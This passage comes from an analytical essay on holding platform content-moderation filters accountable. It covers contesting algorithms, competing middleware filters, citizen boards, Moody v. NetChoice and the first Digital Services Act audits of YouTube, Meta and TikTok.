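| The lecture | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.285 | Dispute; a person decides |

The reviewer watches the lecture, finds that it uses about 1% of the film to make a point about editing, and rules that it can stay. The operator should then train its filter not to propose removal solely because of a match under continuous commentary. The filter should still recognise the thriller, since it is in the video. The contesting algorithm gets the same example and might score the next such lecture at 0.72. One ruling changes a large model very little, but after several hundred the filter might stop marking these lectures.

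Less can be learned from the white noise clip. No person looked at it, so retraining the two systems on that result would only train them to reproduce their own earlier output.

#### What it could achieve

In the earlier example, the filter blocked 29,300 items, 19,800 of them wrongly. Suppose a contesting algorithm disputes 90% of the wrong blocks and 5% of the right ones. People would then have 18,295 disputes to settle, which would take about 610 hours at two minutes each. If they made no mistakes, the share of blocks that are wrong would fall from 68% to 17%. This result depends on the contesting algorithm recognising most of the filter's errors, which it may not do if both were trained on similar material.

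The procedure is biased because the contesting algorithm receives only items that the filter has marked. It can reduce false blocks but cannot find forbidden items that the filter missed. In this example, it would also delay the removal of 475 forbidden items while reviewers considered them. That delay is tolerable for film clips but not for attempts to recruit children for sexual abuse, which an operator would have to hide before settling the dispute.

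Elkin-Koren and Perel value the record of disputes at least as much as the corrections. A platform's periodic report might give the number of items removed without describing them. A record of disputes would show where the filter's decisions differ from a declared set of public values, for example often on film lectures and news footage but rarely on complete films. Courts, regulators and the public would then have specific results to debate. The operator keeps its own filter and its view of the right trade-off. Elkin-Koren and Perel consider this important in the United States, where a law dictating the trade-off to platforms might be unconstitutional.

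### Separating law enforcement from the business

A platform removes some items because they are illegal and others because they break its own rules or would drive away advertisers. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) object to using one system for all these purposes.

Part of their objection is constitutional. In the United States, the right to free speech restrains the government but generally not private companies. A company that enforces the law on the government's behalf might have to meet the same standard as the government. A court can't easily apply that standard if the removal came from software that serves both the government's aims and the company's.

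The other part concerns how such software learns. Suppose a recommendation system tags a historian's lawful videos as "extremist" because many of her viewers also watch extremist channels. The tag may predict clicks well, but if the system that removes illegal material also uses it, that system may remove her videos as unlawful. The reverse can also go wrong, when enforcement software tags a video as "borderline" and the recommendation software then offers it to people who have watched similar videos.

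Content ID mixes purposes in this way. It enforces copyright but also earns YouTube a share of the advertising income when a rights holder chooses to make money from a matched video instead of blocking it. YouTube admits only owners of a "substantial body of original material" that users frequently upload, so the system may not protect an amateur whose work someone has copied.

Elkin-Koren and Perel propose separating two functions. The platform would keep its own system for recommending items and applying its house rules. A second, external system would decide what is illegal, with its own labels, aim and feedback from rulings. Both would examine the same items on the platform's computers, so the company would not have to hand over its data. In a weaker version, the external system would reuse the platform's labels but make its own predictions from them.

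The external system would cover only removals that rest on a legal duty, whereas a contesting algorithm could dispute any removal. A platform that wants to suppress a lawful post could therefore write a house rule against it and avoid external review.

Elkin-Koren and Perel concede that the external system might make more mistakes, because it would lack the platform's knowledge of who watches what. They answer that developers would then have to improve accuracy without intruding on privacy. They leave open who would own what the system learns from the platform's data. They also expect platforms to refuse unless the law compels them, and mention a report that Facebook turned down an outside company's moderation software.

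### Who speaks for the public

The contesting algorithm needs labelled examples, engineers and reviewers, and whoever pays for them can influence which values it represents. If the operator pays, it might prefer a system that rarely raises disputes. Government funding would let the state help decide which speech deserves protection. Civil society organisations are more independent of both but usually have much less money, and they disagree about what the public wants.

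Elkin-Koren and Perel allow for several contesting algorithms, each with a different declared set of values. This fits their aim of preserving disagreement, but it also creates more disputes. If five systems each independently disputed 5% of correct removals, together they would delay almost 23% of them. Someone would have to limit the number of systems or require more than one objection, which would again mean choosing whose values count.

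It is also doubtful whether software can represent a value such as fair use. Elkin-Koren and Perel complain that a filter which counts matching seconds reduces a subtle legal judgement to a number, but their own system would produce a number too. They answer that their system need not get the judgement right, because its purpose is to reveal a controversy that someone else can settle. This is a good answer if a person settles it, as with the lecture. It does not help when a formula decides, or when a new kind of parody gets a low score from both systems and disappears without a dispute.

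The hardest objection to meet is that automated disputes may replace the public argument they are supposed to encourage. Two programs could settle millions of cases overnight without anyone outside the company learning what was at stake, and the operator could cite the procedure as proof that it listens. Elkin-Koren and Perel reply that courts and ordinary appeals cannot handle decisions on this scale, so the choice is between automated disputes and almost none. They see the software as a supplement to public debate that gives people material for the debate and an agreed procedure to use while they disagree.

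That reply holds only if the public can see the disputes. A law that required contesting algorithms would also have to require operators to publish what the two systems disagreed about and how each kind of case ended, with private details removed. It would need to give groups like those Cohen and Suzor describe a way to use those records to challenge the rule itself. Otherwise, Instagram might have restored Marotta's post within a second without ever having to explain what it allows people to say about Hitler.

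## The case for competing filters

When Instagram rejected his appeal, Manny Marotta could have closed his account and posted his hundred-year-old news elsewhere. But his readers would have stayed on Instagram, where they had their friends and other reasons to use it, so he had little leverage over the company.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people badly served by an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, argue that both are weak on a network like Facebook. A user who leaves loses touch with her friends there unless they all leave with her, and a company seldom changes much in response to complaints from people who pay it nothing. Audits and challenges are better organised kinds of complaint. Supporters of competing filters want to make exit easier by letting people replace the filter while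 staying on the network.

### Why switching could work better than complaining

A reader who can switch to a competing filter does not have to prove that the old one was wrong. She gets her remedy the same day, and the operator loses her as a user even if it disagrees with her. An auditor, by contrast, needs access, a standard and a regulator who will act on the findings, and a person who challenges a decision needs notice, evidence and an independent reviewer.

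Being able to switch filters also deals with disagreements that no audit or appeal can settle. If two neighbours weigh missed threats against false blocks differently, no single threshold will suit them both, however accurate the model, but each can choose a filter with a threshold that suits them. People who disagree about an uncaptioned photograph of Hitler could likewise choose filters that treat it differently.

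Zuckerman and Brickman call middleware "a feature request with teeth". Their main example is Block Party, which the software engineer Tracy Chou created after people harassed her on Twitter. Twitter let her block a man who had sent her a death threat, but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or reposted the threat. Block Party did that in one step. By building the feature instead of asking Twitter for it and waiting, Chou gave it to users at once and showed Twitter that people wanted it.

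The weakness in this argument is that users will only leave a filter over faults they notice, and they rarely notice a false block. A filter could win customers by keeping their feeds pleasant while wrongly blocking thousands of posts. Competition will reduce false blocks only if people can compare what different filters show them, or if filters label posts instead of hiding them.

Competing filters also help authors less than readers. If most of an author's readers choose a filter that blocks her posts, she can't switch them to another. Supporters can reply that nobody has to listen to her, which is a good reply if her readers know what their filter blocks.

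### From website labels to middleware

The blocking software of the 1990s came with its maker's judgements, so a school that bought Cyber Patrol got Cyber Patrol's list of blocked sites. In 1996 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for labels called the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). PICS separated the judgements from the software. A church, a teachers' union or a page's own author could rate the page, say 3 out of 4 for violence, and a parent could tell the browser whose labels to trust and which scores to block.

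Microsoft built PICS into Internet Explorer, but most sites never got labels, so a parent who blocked every unlabelled page lost most of the web. In 1997 the law professor Lawrence Lessig objected that a government or internet provider could use the same labels to block pages before they reached the user, who might not know about the blocking.

PICS did not need to deal with storage, because anyone could put up a web page. By 2019, a few companies stored and filtered most people's posts. In his essay *Protocols, Not Platforms*, the technology writer Mike Masnick proposed separating these jobs through protocols, shared technical rules that any company's software can follow. Email already works this way, so Gmail and Outlook users can write to each other even though their spam filters differ. Masnick extended the choice from labels to the whole service, so that people could change their host,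 app or filter and still reach one another.

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed an "editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers", which would let people stay on the existing platforms. The group brought the word "middleware" into wide use for this layer. The group was particularly worried about political power. A company that ranks the news for much of a country might sway an election, either deliberately or because someone had manipulated its software. If many providers did the ranking, no single one could have so much influence, even if each had its own bias.

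The group left open who would build middleware and who would pay for it. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) took up both questions in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, after a meeting of engineers, academics and activists. They compare business models, suggest ways to share the computing and identify American laws that hinder middleware, including the ban on breaking technical locks that made it risky to decrypt blocklists. They want Congress to exempt middleware from that ban permanently, rather than for three years at a time.

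### How one post reaches three readers

Suppose a volunteer finds a dead seal on a beach. She posts a photograph with blood around the animal's mouth and writes that bird flu has reached the colony, so people should keep their dogs away. In a system with separate services, the post travels like this:

1. The host, which is the company or server that holds the post, stores it and gives it an address. The host compares the photograph with known illegal images, finds no match and leaves the post up.
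2. Labelling services examine the post. One of them looks for gore and attaches the label "gore". Another, run by vets, attaches "confirmed outbreak". Each label is a short record with the post's address, the judgement and the name of the service that made it. The post itself does not change.
3. A ranking service that the reader has chosen selects posts for her and returns a list of their addresses in order. Hers specialises in coastal news and puts the seal third, partly because of the vets' label.
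4. The reader's app fetches the posts from the host, applies her settings for each label and displays the result.

The same post can therefore look different to three people:

| Reader | Labelling services | Setting for "gore" | Ranking service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog owner | Gore, vets | Warn | Coastal news | Third in the feed, with the photograph behind a warning |
| Father who shares a tablet with his children | Gore | Hide | Family and friends | Does not see the post |
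| Wildlife photographer | Vets | None | Newest first | Sees the whole post, in order of time |

Bluesky, a social network that Twitter originally funded, works roughly along these lines.

Suppose the first labelling service was wrong, and the "blood" was red seaweed. On a platform with one filter, the mistake could have hidden the warning from everybody. With competing filters, it affects only people who use that service, although other services may make the same mistake. If the labels are public, the volunteer can also see which service made the error and ask for a correction.

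### What the host still decides

Readers who choose their own filters still won't control every decision. Hogg and colleagues expect large platforms that accept middleware to keep removing illegal, violent and threatening material for everyone. The platforms have good reason to do so. If someone publishes a woman's home address so that others will harass her, a filter that hides the post from her does little to protect her while everyone else can read it.

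The host can also close accounts and decide how much outside services may read. A post the host removes never reaches the labelling and ranking services, so no choice of filter can bring it back. Marotta's post might have been removed this way, and he would then still have needed an audit or an appeal.

Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, would leave the host with much less. She divides the making of a feed into four stages:

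- The inventory is everything the platform could show.
- The integrity check removes or demotes posts that break the rules.
- Candidate generation narrows millions of posts to a few hundred.
- Ranking puts those in order.

Singh would have the platform run only the inventory and leave the rest to middleware. People who wanted nothing removed could choose a service that only ranked content.

This would give users more control over house rules, but it would work poorly for illegal material. Images of child sexual abuse harm the child whichever filter readers choose. Under the DSA, a host that knows about an illegal item and does not act promptly can also lose its protection from liability. The host would therefore probably have to keep part of the integrity check.

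### With or without the platform's permission

Some middleware works only as long as a platform allows it, because it depends on the platform's application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software can read the platform's data or send it instructions. Block Party used Twitter's API to offer a mass-blocking tool that people could use in place of Twitter's own blocking feature. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company sharply raised the price of API access, and Block Party had to stop offering the tool.

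Other tools work in the user's browser and do not need an API. Tournesol, a research project, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and uses their answers to recommend videos. Its browser extension shows these recommendations on YouTube. Louis Barclay's Unfollow Everything automatically unfollowed everyone on a user's Facebook account, which Facebook's API does not permit.

A browser tool can hide or reorder what the platform sends, and it can add items from elsewhere. Tournesol can recommend a video that YouTube ranked low, but it can't restore one that YouTube deleted. Such tools are therefore better at catching missed items than at undoing false blocks. They also generally don't work in a platform's phone app.

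Platforms can fight these tools by changing their code or going to court. Facebook used an American law against computer hacking to sue Power Ventures, whose software connected to Facebook without permission. Hogg and colleagues report that the case lasted nearly a decade and put the company out of business. Zuckerman asked a court to rule that he could lawfully release a new version of Unfollow Everything. The judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, but said he could file again once he had. Investors have little reason to fund software that a platform might sue over.

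### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford who previously worked for Google, suggested in 2019 that Facebook let outside providers curate its feeds. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), she asked whether such middleware was technically feasible, who would earn the revenue, who would pay to review content and what would happen to the privacy of users' friends. She later contributed to the report by Hogg and colleagues, which offers answers to several of these questions.

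#### Technical feasibility

Hogg and colleagues estimate that people post perhaps 500 million items on X each day, or about 5,800 a second. A company replacing X's ranking entirely would have to collect and index all of these items, then choose among them in a fraction of a second whenever someone opened the app. A small company could not afford to do that alone.

Labelling is much easier, because the service needs to check only the posts already selected for its users. A service with 10,000 users who each saw 300 posts a day would check at most 3 million posts a day, or 0.6% of the total. For ranking, a few large companies could build the indexes and let many small ones use them. The middleware company could also run its software on the platform's computers. This would save it most of the expense, but the platform would have to become something like a cloud computing company, and Hogg and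 colleagues doubt that many platforms would do so unless they were paid or legally required to.

#### Revenue

Most large platforms depend on advertising, so they lose money if a new filter makes people spend less time on them. Grayjay, an app that combines videos from eight platforms, is an extreme case. It shows YouTube videos without the advertisements, which deprives both YouTube and the videos' creators of income. YouTube has demanded that Grayjay stop. Zuckerman and Brickman support middleware in general, but they side with the creators on this point.

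Middleware companies could charge subscriptions, share advertising income with the platform or rely on donations. Subscriptions suit people with an urgent need, such as Block Party's customers, but most people never change their default settings and probably won't pay to do so. A company that depends on advertising has the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling. None of these models has yet supported a large market.

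Zuckerman and Brickman propose that large platforms should have to offer an API at a reasonable multiple of its cost. A platform could not, for example, charge $1 for an operation that costs it $0.0001. That would prevent platforms from driving middleware companies out of business through high API prices, though those companies would still need paying customers.

#### The cost of reviewing content

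The people who review difficult cases need to understand the language and the local politics. Earlier, reviewers needed about 610 hours to settle the disputes from a million items. If ten competing services each did this work, they would need about 6,100 hours in total.

Competing filters could avoid duplicating most of their review work by buying labels from the same specialists, such as fact-checkers or a charity that knows a region well. But if all the filters rely on the same fact-checker, a reader who switches between them will meet the same mistakes. Sharing reviewers saves money partly by giving up some of the variety that justifies having several filters.

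#### Friends' privacy

A user can agree to let a middleware company read her private posts, but to rank her feed the company also needs posts from friends who have not agreed. In the best-known abuse of such access, a researcher used a personality quiz to collect data on 87 million Facebook users and gave it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook then restricted what outside developers could see.

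Running the middleware on the platform's computers would largely solve this problem, since the outside company would never receive the posts. A tool that ran entirely on the user's device could avoid it too. Singh instead relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people gave it. People expect Facebook to use their posts to fill their friends' feeds, so a middleware company that used them only for this would respect the same norm. Singh wants a data protection law, and possibly licences and audits, to hold companies to that norm. Middleware would then need its own inspectors, although its supporters often present it as an alternative to inspection.

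### Singh's two conditions

If middleware depends on a platform's goodwill, the platform can favour its own filter or cut off a rival that becomes popular. Singh gives several examples of platforms restricting rivals. When Google launched a social network, Facebook barred apps that used its API from connecting to competing networks. After Twitter bought the video app Vine, Facebook changed its API so that people could no longer upload Vine videos to Facebook.

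Singh's first condition is therefore that the law require platforms to give every middleware company access to their APIs on the same terms. She expects this requirement alone to fail, because a platform with its own recommender (the software that selects and ranks posts) would have a constant incentive to make rivals' software work slightly worse. A regulator would have to examine every change to the API for hidden favouritism. Users might also stay with the platform's recommender out of habit. Her second condition is that platforms not be allowed to offer their own recommenders.

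The second condition would be harder to defend in an American court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the Supreme Court's justices indicated that a platform has a constitutional right to apply its own editorial policies to its main feed. Hogg and colleagues argue that an access law might survive because the platform could still offer its own ranking beside the others, which Singh's ban would prevent.

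Even with both conditions in place, Singh accepts that a few companies may come to dominate middleware, much as the American telephone industry consolidated again after the government broke up AT&T. She still thinks the breakup was worthwhile, and cites a study by Watzinger and Schnitzer which found that patents in technologies AT&T's Bell companies worked on rose by 19% a year relative to similar technologies they did not work on. She calls separation "only the first step" and would add strict merger control and minimum rules on data.

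Another of Singh's examples raises a difficulty for her plan. In 2009, Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to show Windows users a choice of browsers. Microsoft later lost its lead in browsers, but it also lost it in countries where users weren't offered the choice, so Singh doubts that offering it made much difference. If people rarely choose carefully, banning Facebook's recommender could send most of them to the replacement with the most familiar name. Others wouldn't choose at all, and somebody would have to pick a filter for them, because a platform has to show posts in some order.

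## The case for governing the rules first

Whoever picks a filter for people who never choose one also picks the rules it enforces. Auditors measure a filter against existing rules, reviewers apply those rules to individual posts, and competitors write their own. None of this settles who should decide what a dominant filter is for. Some scholars want the public to decide that before anyone tests how well the filter works. Their opponents think no public body should have that power, because it could use the filter to censor.

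### A bad rule that a filter applies well

Imagine a social network that forbids posts accusing a named employer of unsafe conditions unless an official inspector has confirmed the danger. The operator wrote the rule after several companies threatened to sue. Its filter blocks 40,000 posts in one year. Auditors check all of them and find that 200 did not break the rule. All 200 authors appeal, and each wins within a day.

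One of the other 39,800 posts is a warehouse worker's photograph of a fire exit that her manager has chained shut. No inspector has seen the chain, so the filter applied the rule correctly and she has no grounds for an appeal. The audit and the appeals have worked as they should, but people on the network still can't warn each other about a dangerous workplace.

Improving the filter would make things worse. Suppose it missed another 10,000 posts that broke the rule, and some of them reached workers in time to help. If the operator improved the model until it missed only 1,000, the filter would do better in the next audit, but fewer of the helpful posts would reach workers.

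Facebook had the opposite problem in 2020, when it applied a defensible rule badly. On 6 March, the company banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic (Douek, 2021, *Governing Online Speech*). A month later, its software was also obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff. A more accurate filter or quick appeals could have repaired most of that damage.

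An appeal body could have the power to strike down the workplace rule as well as individual blocks. It would then need a higher standard to judge the rule by, such as human rights law, and somebody would have to decide what that standard required of a social network.

Inspection would be necessary even with good rules. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine* points out that enforcers can apply a neutral-looking rule very differently to different groups, and that nobody can discover this by reading the rule.

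### Why Douek distrusts case-by-case review

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks most people picture content moderation as a court system, in which a company writes rules, moderators apply them to posts, and unhappy users appeal. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that this picture leads lawmakers to give users more and more rights of appeal. She calls the result "accountability theatre", because companies make the most important choices before any individual case arises.

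She gave several examples in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*. When unrest seemed possible, Facebook has reduced the spread of posts that draw many reactions and enforced its rules more strictly, accepting more false blocks. Someone who reviewed a single demoted post would not see that decision. In 2016, Russian accounts using false identities worked together to spread material as harmless as Bernie Sanders colouring books. A reviewer who looked only at a colouring book would see no reason to remove it.

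Douek also argues that errors are unavoidable at Facebook's scale. She estimated that the company had taken down about 300,000 items during her conversation with Hendrix. It therefore has to choose which errors it prefers, as it did with masks.

Appeals are a poor guide to that choice because they come mostly from one side. Douek cites Oversight Board figures showing 20 appeals to restore the user's own post for every appeal to remove someone else's. She sees no reason to believe that Facebook's errors are that lopsided. Readers' reports probably lean the other way, towards items the filter missed, so an operator that relied on either source alone could adjust its filter in the wrong direction.

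She would have companies publish yearly plans that set out their rules, how they will enforce them and what might go wrong, then report on whether they kept to the plans. She would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from the lobbyists and growth teams who have reasons to interfere. This is similar to, but simpler than, the separation of functions that Elkin-Koren and Perel propose.

Douek is persuasive about the limits of appeals, but appeals still matter to the person whose post is missing, and they sometimes reveal a wider fault. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, the law professor Kate Klonick replies that the choice between the old approach and the new one is false.

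The bigger gap is that Douek's remedies leave the company in charge of the rules. The network that blocked the photograph of the fire exit could file an excellent plan, follow it exactly, and still block the photograph. Douek accepts this. She told Hendrix that people will never agree on the substance of speech rules, and that the American government would violate the Constitution if it imposed such rules, or even a target error rate.

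### Boards of randomly chosen citizens

In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Aytac wants to take the final decision about how posts are ranked away from companies. He argues that no ranking is neutral. A feed that matches what users already like gives minority opinions little chance to win people over, while a feed that promotes those opinions misrepresents what most people think. Either choice favours one idea of political equality over another, and a few companies currently make that choice for everyone.

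Competing filters would spread this power more widely, but Aytac fears they would also break up the shared audience that makes a large network useful for public debate. He would keep the network whole and put a Citizen Board of Governance inside each of the biggest companies. A lottery, weighted to reflect the population and the platform's users, would select 51 citizens for three-year terms, with a third replaced each year. Service would be voluntary and well paid, so people who need a wage could afford to accept. Each of the country's ten biggest political parties would appoint one expert to help train and advise the members.

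A board could freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one or order a replacement. If it concluded, for example, that a feed was burying local news, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The board holds a public hearing and explains why the problem matters to democratic debate.
2. It describes the feed it wants by effects that people can measure, such as the share of users who see a local story each week.
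3. It invites bids and picks a team, perhaps from a university or from within the company.
4. The company has to cooperate with the team and pay part of the bill.
5. The board checks whether the new feed has the effects it asked for.

The members couldn't write the software and would have trouble judging what engineers told them about it. Aytac therefore proposes adversarial hearings, in which experts who disagree challenge each other's claims in front of the board. If the company's engineers said that their feed showed fewer women only because it predicted clicks accurately, rival engineers could dispute the assumptions behind that claim. Each term would also have to include a hearing on what the board should work on. Campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send representatives, and the board would have to relate its agenda to the issues they raised.

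Aytac prefers these boards to extensive state regulation because it would let politicians influence how many people see criticism of them. He compares this to a defendant choosing his own jury. Citizens chosen by lottery have no campaign to fund and can't seek re-election, so a lobbyist has less to offer them. The courts could overrule a board that discriminated, restricted free speech unacceptably or strayed from matters of democratic communication, but could not consider whether its decision was good for democracy.

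Some critics of citizen assemblies object that nobody elected the members. Aytac replies that the boards would take power from companies that nobody elected either, and leave parliament's powers alone. That is a fair reply to someone who must choose between the boards and the companies, but it doesn't answer someone who wants neither to have so much power.

The boards are also too small, and Aytac admits that 51 members is far from ideal. In a plain lottery, a group that made up 2% of the population would have nobody on a given board about 36% of the time. The organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but they would have to decide which groups deserved them. Politicians would also have more influence than the design suggests, because parliament would have to create the boards and experts appointed by the parties would supervise the lottery.

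### Huq's islands of integrity

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, starts from research on poor and corrupt states. Some public bodies there work well even though most do not, and researchers call them "islands of integrity". Nigeria's food and drug regulator and the Indian Institutes of Technology are examples. These bodies tend to have leaders who believe in a public mission, control over whom they hire or admit, and some way to stop powerful outsiders from interfering.

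Huq, in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), finds the same qualities online at Wikipedia and the BBC. A charity runs Wikipedia, so no investor can buy it and demand more advertising. At the BBC, data scientists and editors build the recommendation software together, and editors keep checking whether it serves the broadcaster's public purposes. Huq wants more platforms to have owners legally protected from takeovers and pressure for profit. He also proposes labels that explain how a feed works, software that users can teach to adjust their own feeds, and disclosure of which companies' advertisements appear beside false news.

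He criticizes existing laws for listing harms without describing what a good platform would do. He also thinks it naive to expect profit-seeking companies to report their own faults candidly, as the DSA's yearly risk assessments require.

Huq's plan involves less compulsion than Aytac's, but it would take longer to reach most users, because their friends are still on Instagram. Huq concedes that neither of his examples is really a social platform or works on that scale, and that starting small may not be enough. An institution protected from the market can still depend on the state, as the BBC does, since the British government has a large say in how much money it receives. A public mission can also be controversial. One European broadcaster's software identifies people who watch narrow, one-sided material and recommends something more varied, which some of those viewers would consider meddling.

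### What an official could do with a filter

A minister who wanted people to read less about a strike could ask the operator to lower the threshold for "incitement" from 0.8 to 0.6 for a fortnight, without banning anything. The published rule would stay the same, and the demoted authors might never find out. Censorship by statute or court order usually leaves a document that someone can challenge, but an unannounced change to a threshold might leave no record outside the company.

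Governments already pressure the companies that run filters. Douek told Hendrix that Russia was threatening Facebook and its employees if the company did not moderate as the government wished. She also said that moderation is easy for a censor who doesn't care about blocking posts by mistake. A platform can suppress discussion of the tennis player Peng Shuai, who disappeared from public view in 2021, by removing every mention of tennis, including messages from parents arranging after-school lessons.

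Democracies have courts and elections to restrain officials, so these examples don't prove that every public rule leads to censorship. But a government that creates the means to direct a filter can't choose who will govern next. Citizen boards would make political control harder, but 26 of 51 members could still vote to bury posts about an unpopular religion. Aytac relies on the courts to block such a decision.

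### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to limit what large platforms could remove or demote. Texas barred them from suppressing a post because of its viewpoint. The Texas law's main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court compared platforms to newspaper editors. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards is itself expressing something. The First Amendment therefore protects those choices, even if the platform accepts most posts and nobody mistakes a user's opinion for the company's.

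Kagan listed posts that the Texas law would have stopped platforms from disfavouring because of their viewpoint, including support for Nazi ideology and encouragement of teenage suicide. She wrote that a state may want the public to hear a wider range of views but can't force a private company to change its mix of speech to achieve a better balance.

The Court sent both cases back without finally ruling on either law, because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's and had not worked out what else the laws covered, such as private messages. Goldman (2024) expected a final resolution to take years. No justice dissented, but AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) describes the separate opinions by Justices Thomas and Alito as sometimes reading more like dissents.

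The majority also said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without the company's own content standards. A state might therefore have more freedom to regulate software that predicts clicks than software that demotes hate speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the main part of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children, partly because NetChoice had not shown that such feeds generally express a message.

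Another appeals court used the editorial argument against a platform. Nylah Anderson, a child, died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video on TikTok. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the judges held in August 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside that protection. Huq criticises the decision for leaving liability without a clear limit, since every ranking choice affects which harmful posts people see.

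In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Huq reads the ruling as suggesting that laws about who controls a platform face weaker constitutional limits than laws about what it shows. If he is right, a legislature might be able to change who writes a filter's rules even where it can't write them itself. But the case involved a foreign owner and national security, so it is weak support for installing citizen boards at American companies.

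Moody is a serious obstacle to such boards in the United States. Aytac argues for public control mainly because every ranking reflects somebody's values, and the Court gave a similar reason for protecting a company's ranking from it.

### Is a dominant company's filter censorship?

Douek told Hendrix that Facebook and Twitter make far more decisions about speech in a minute than the government does in a year, so she finds it unsatisfactory to ignore the companies just because they are private. Some people reserve the word "censorship" for governments, because a company can't fine or imprison anyone and a user can leave.

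Huq draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are dominated, and so unfree, if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person is kind. On this view, the operator's power over the warehouse worker is objectionable even in a year when the operator blocks nothing she writes.

The disagreement is partly about how easily people can switch to another service. *Content Moderation*, an article published by Libertarianism.org, is wary of government involvement but accepts that moderation threatens free speech when a single firm is dominant enough to keep speakers from willing audiences. Someone can agree and still oppose public control of the filter, because more competition could be the remedy. The Court in *Moody* expressly allowed governments to enforce competition law to widen access to information.

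### Can procedure leave content alone?

Many people who distrust both companies and governments would let the law regulate only procedure. The operator would choose its own rules, but the law would require it to publish them, give reasons for its decisions and hear appeals.

American judges disagree about whether even this is neutral. Florida and Texas required platforms to explain individual removals. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from moderating at all, while another thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had. The Supreme Court left the matter to the lower courts. In September 2024, an appeals court found that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects.

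The cost of following a procedure can affect what an operator removes. If an operator has to explain every removal but not every decision to leave a post up, it saves money by removing less. The effect is probably greatest for small companies. According to Verfassungsblog (2022), the heaviest duties in the Commission's draft of the DSA applied to platforms with as few as fifty people, whereas Facebook had about 30,000 working on moderation alone.

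These side effects may be worth accepting to get notice and appeals. A more serious problem is that procedural rules can't correct a bad content rule. Douek prefers that companies assess what might interfere with enforcing their own rules, because a regulator who assesses risks to society has to decide which speech is harmful. Under her approach, the network would have to explain its workplace rule clearly and enforce it consistently, but the photograph of the chained fire exit would stay blocked. A regulator could restore it only by deciding that people should be free to post such warnings before an inspector arrives.

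## Can outsiders establish what a filter does?

A citizen board that ordered a feed with more local news would need somebody to check that the company had delivered it. Regulators have the same problem, as does anyone who wants to hold an operator to its own published rules. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest services to admit auditors and answer researchers' requests for data. Researchers have also kept testing the services without asking permission. So far, outsiders have learned a fair amount about what filters show people but much less about what they hold back.

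### The first official audits

Nineteen services published their first audits under the Act at the end of 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The firms brought habits from financial auditing. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, gives the example of a bank's auditor, who examines the procedures for spotting suspicious payments rather than every payment. She notes that financial auditors have standards that took decades to develop, whereas platforms report different things in different formats. Platforms supplied some of the benchmarks in these audits, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

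Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, closely read four of the reports, about 180 pages in all. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers chose three duties that depend on how software behaves, so reading a company's policies can't show whether it complies. A platform must let users change how it personalises their feeds, must not show minors advertisements based on profiles of them, and must not let advertisers target anyone by sensitive data such as health or political opinions. For each platform and duty, the researchers recorded what the auditors said they did, what evidence they cited, which limits they admitted and what they concluded.

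| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the feed | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Reported validating how YouTube tells minors from adults, without giving an accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
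| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

A settings switch that did nothing would have passed the check on Facebook and Instagram described in the first row. The check on YouTube was better because the auditors examined the system's output, but they did not report how much the recommendations changed. Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors, so its compliance depends on identifying them. Meta and its auditor would both count a fifteen-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth as an adult.

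KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the year, and gave a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their work reached negative conclusions, while those who made claims without publishing evidence reached positive ones. If this is generally true, it discourages auditors from attempting hard tests, because they are more likely to discover that they can't finish them.

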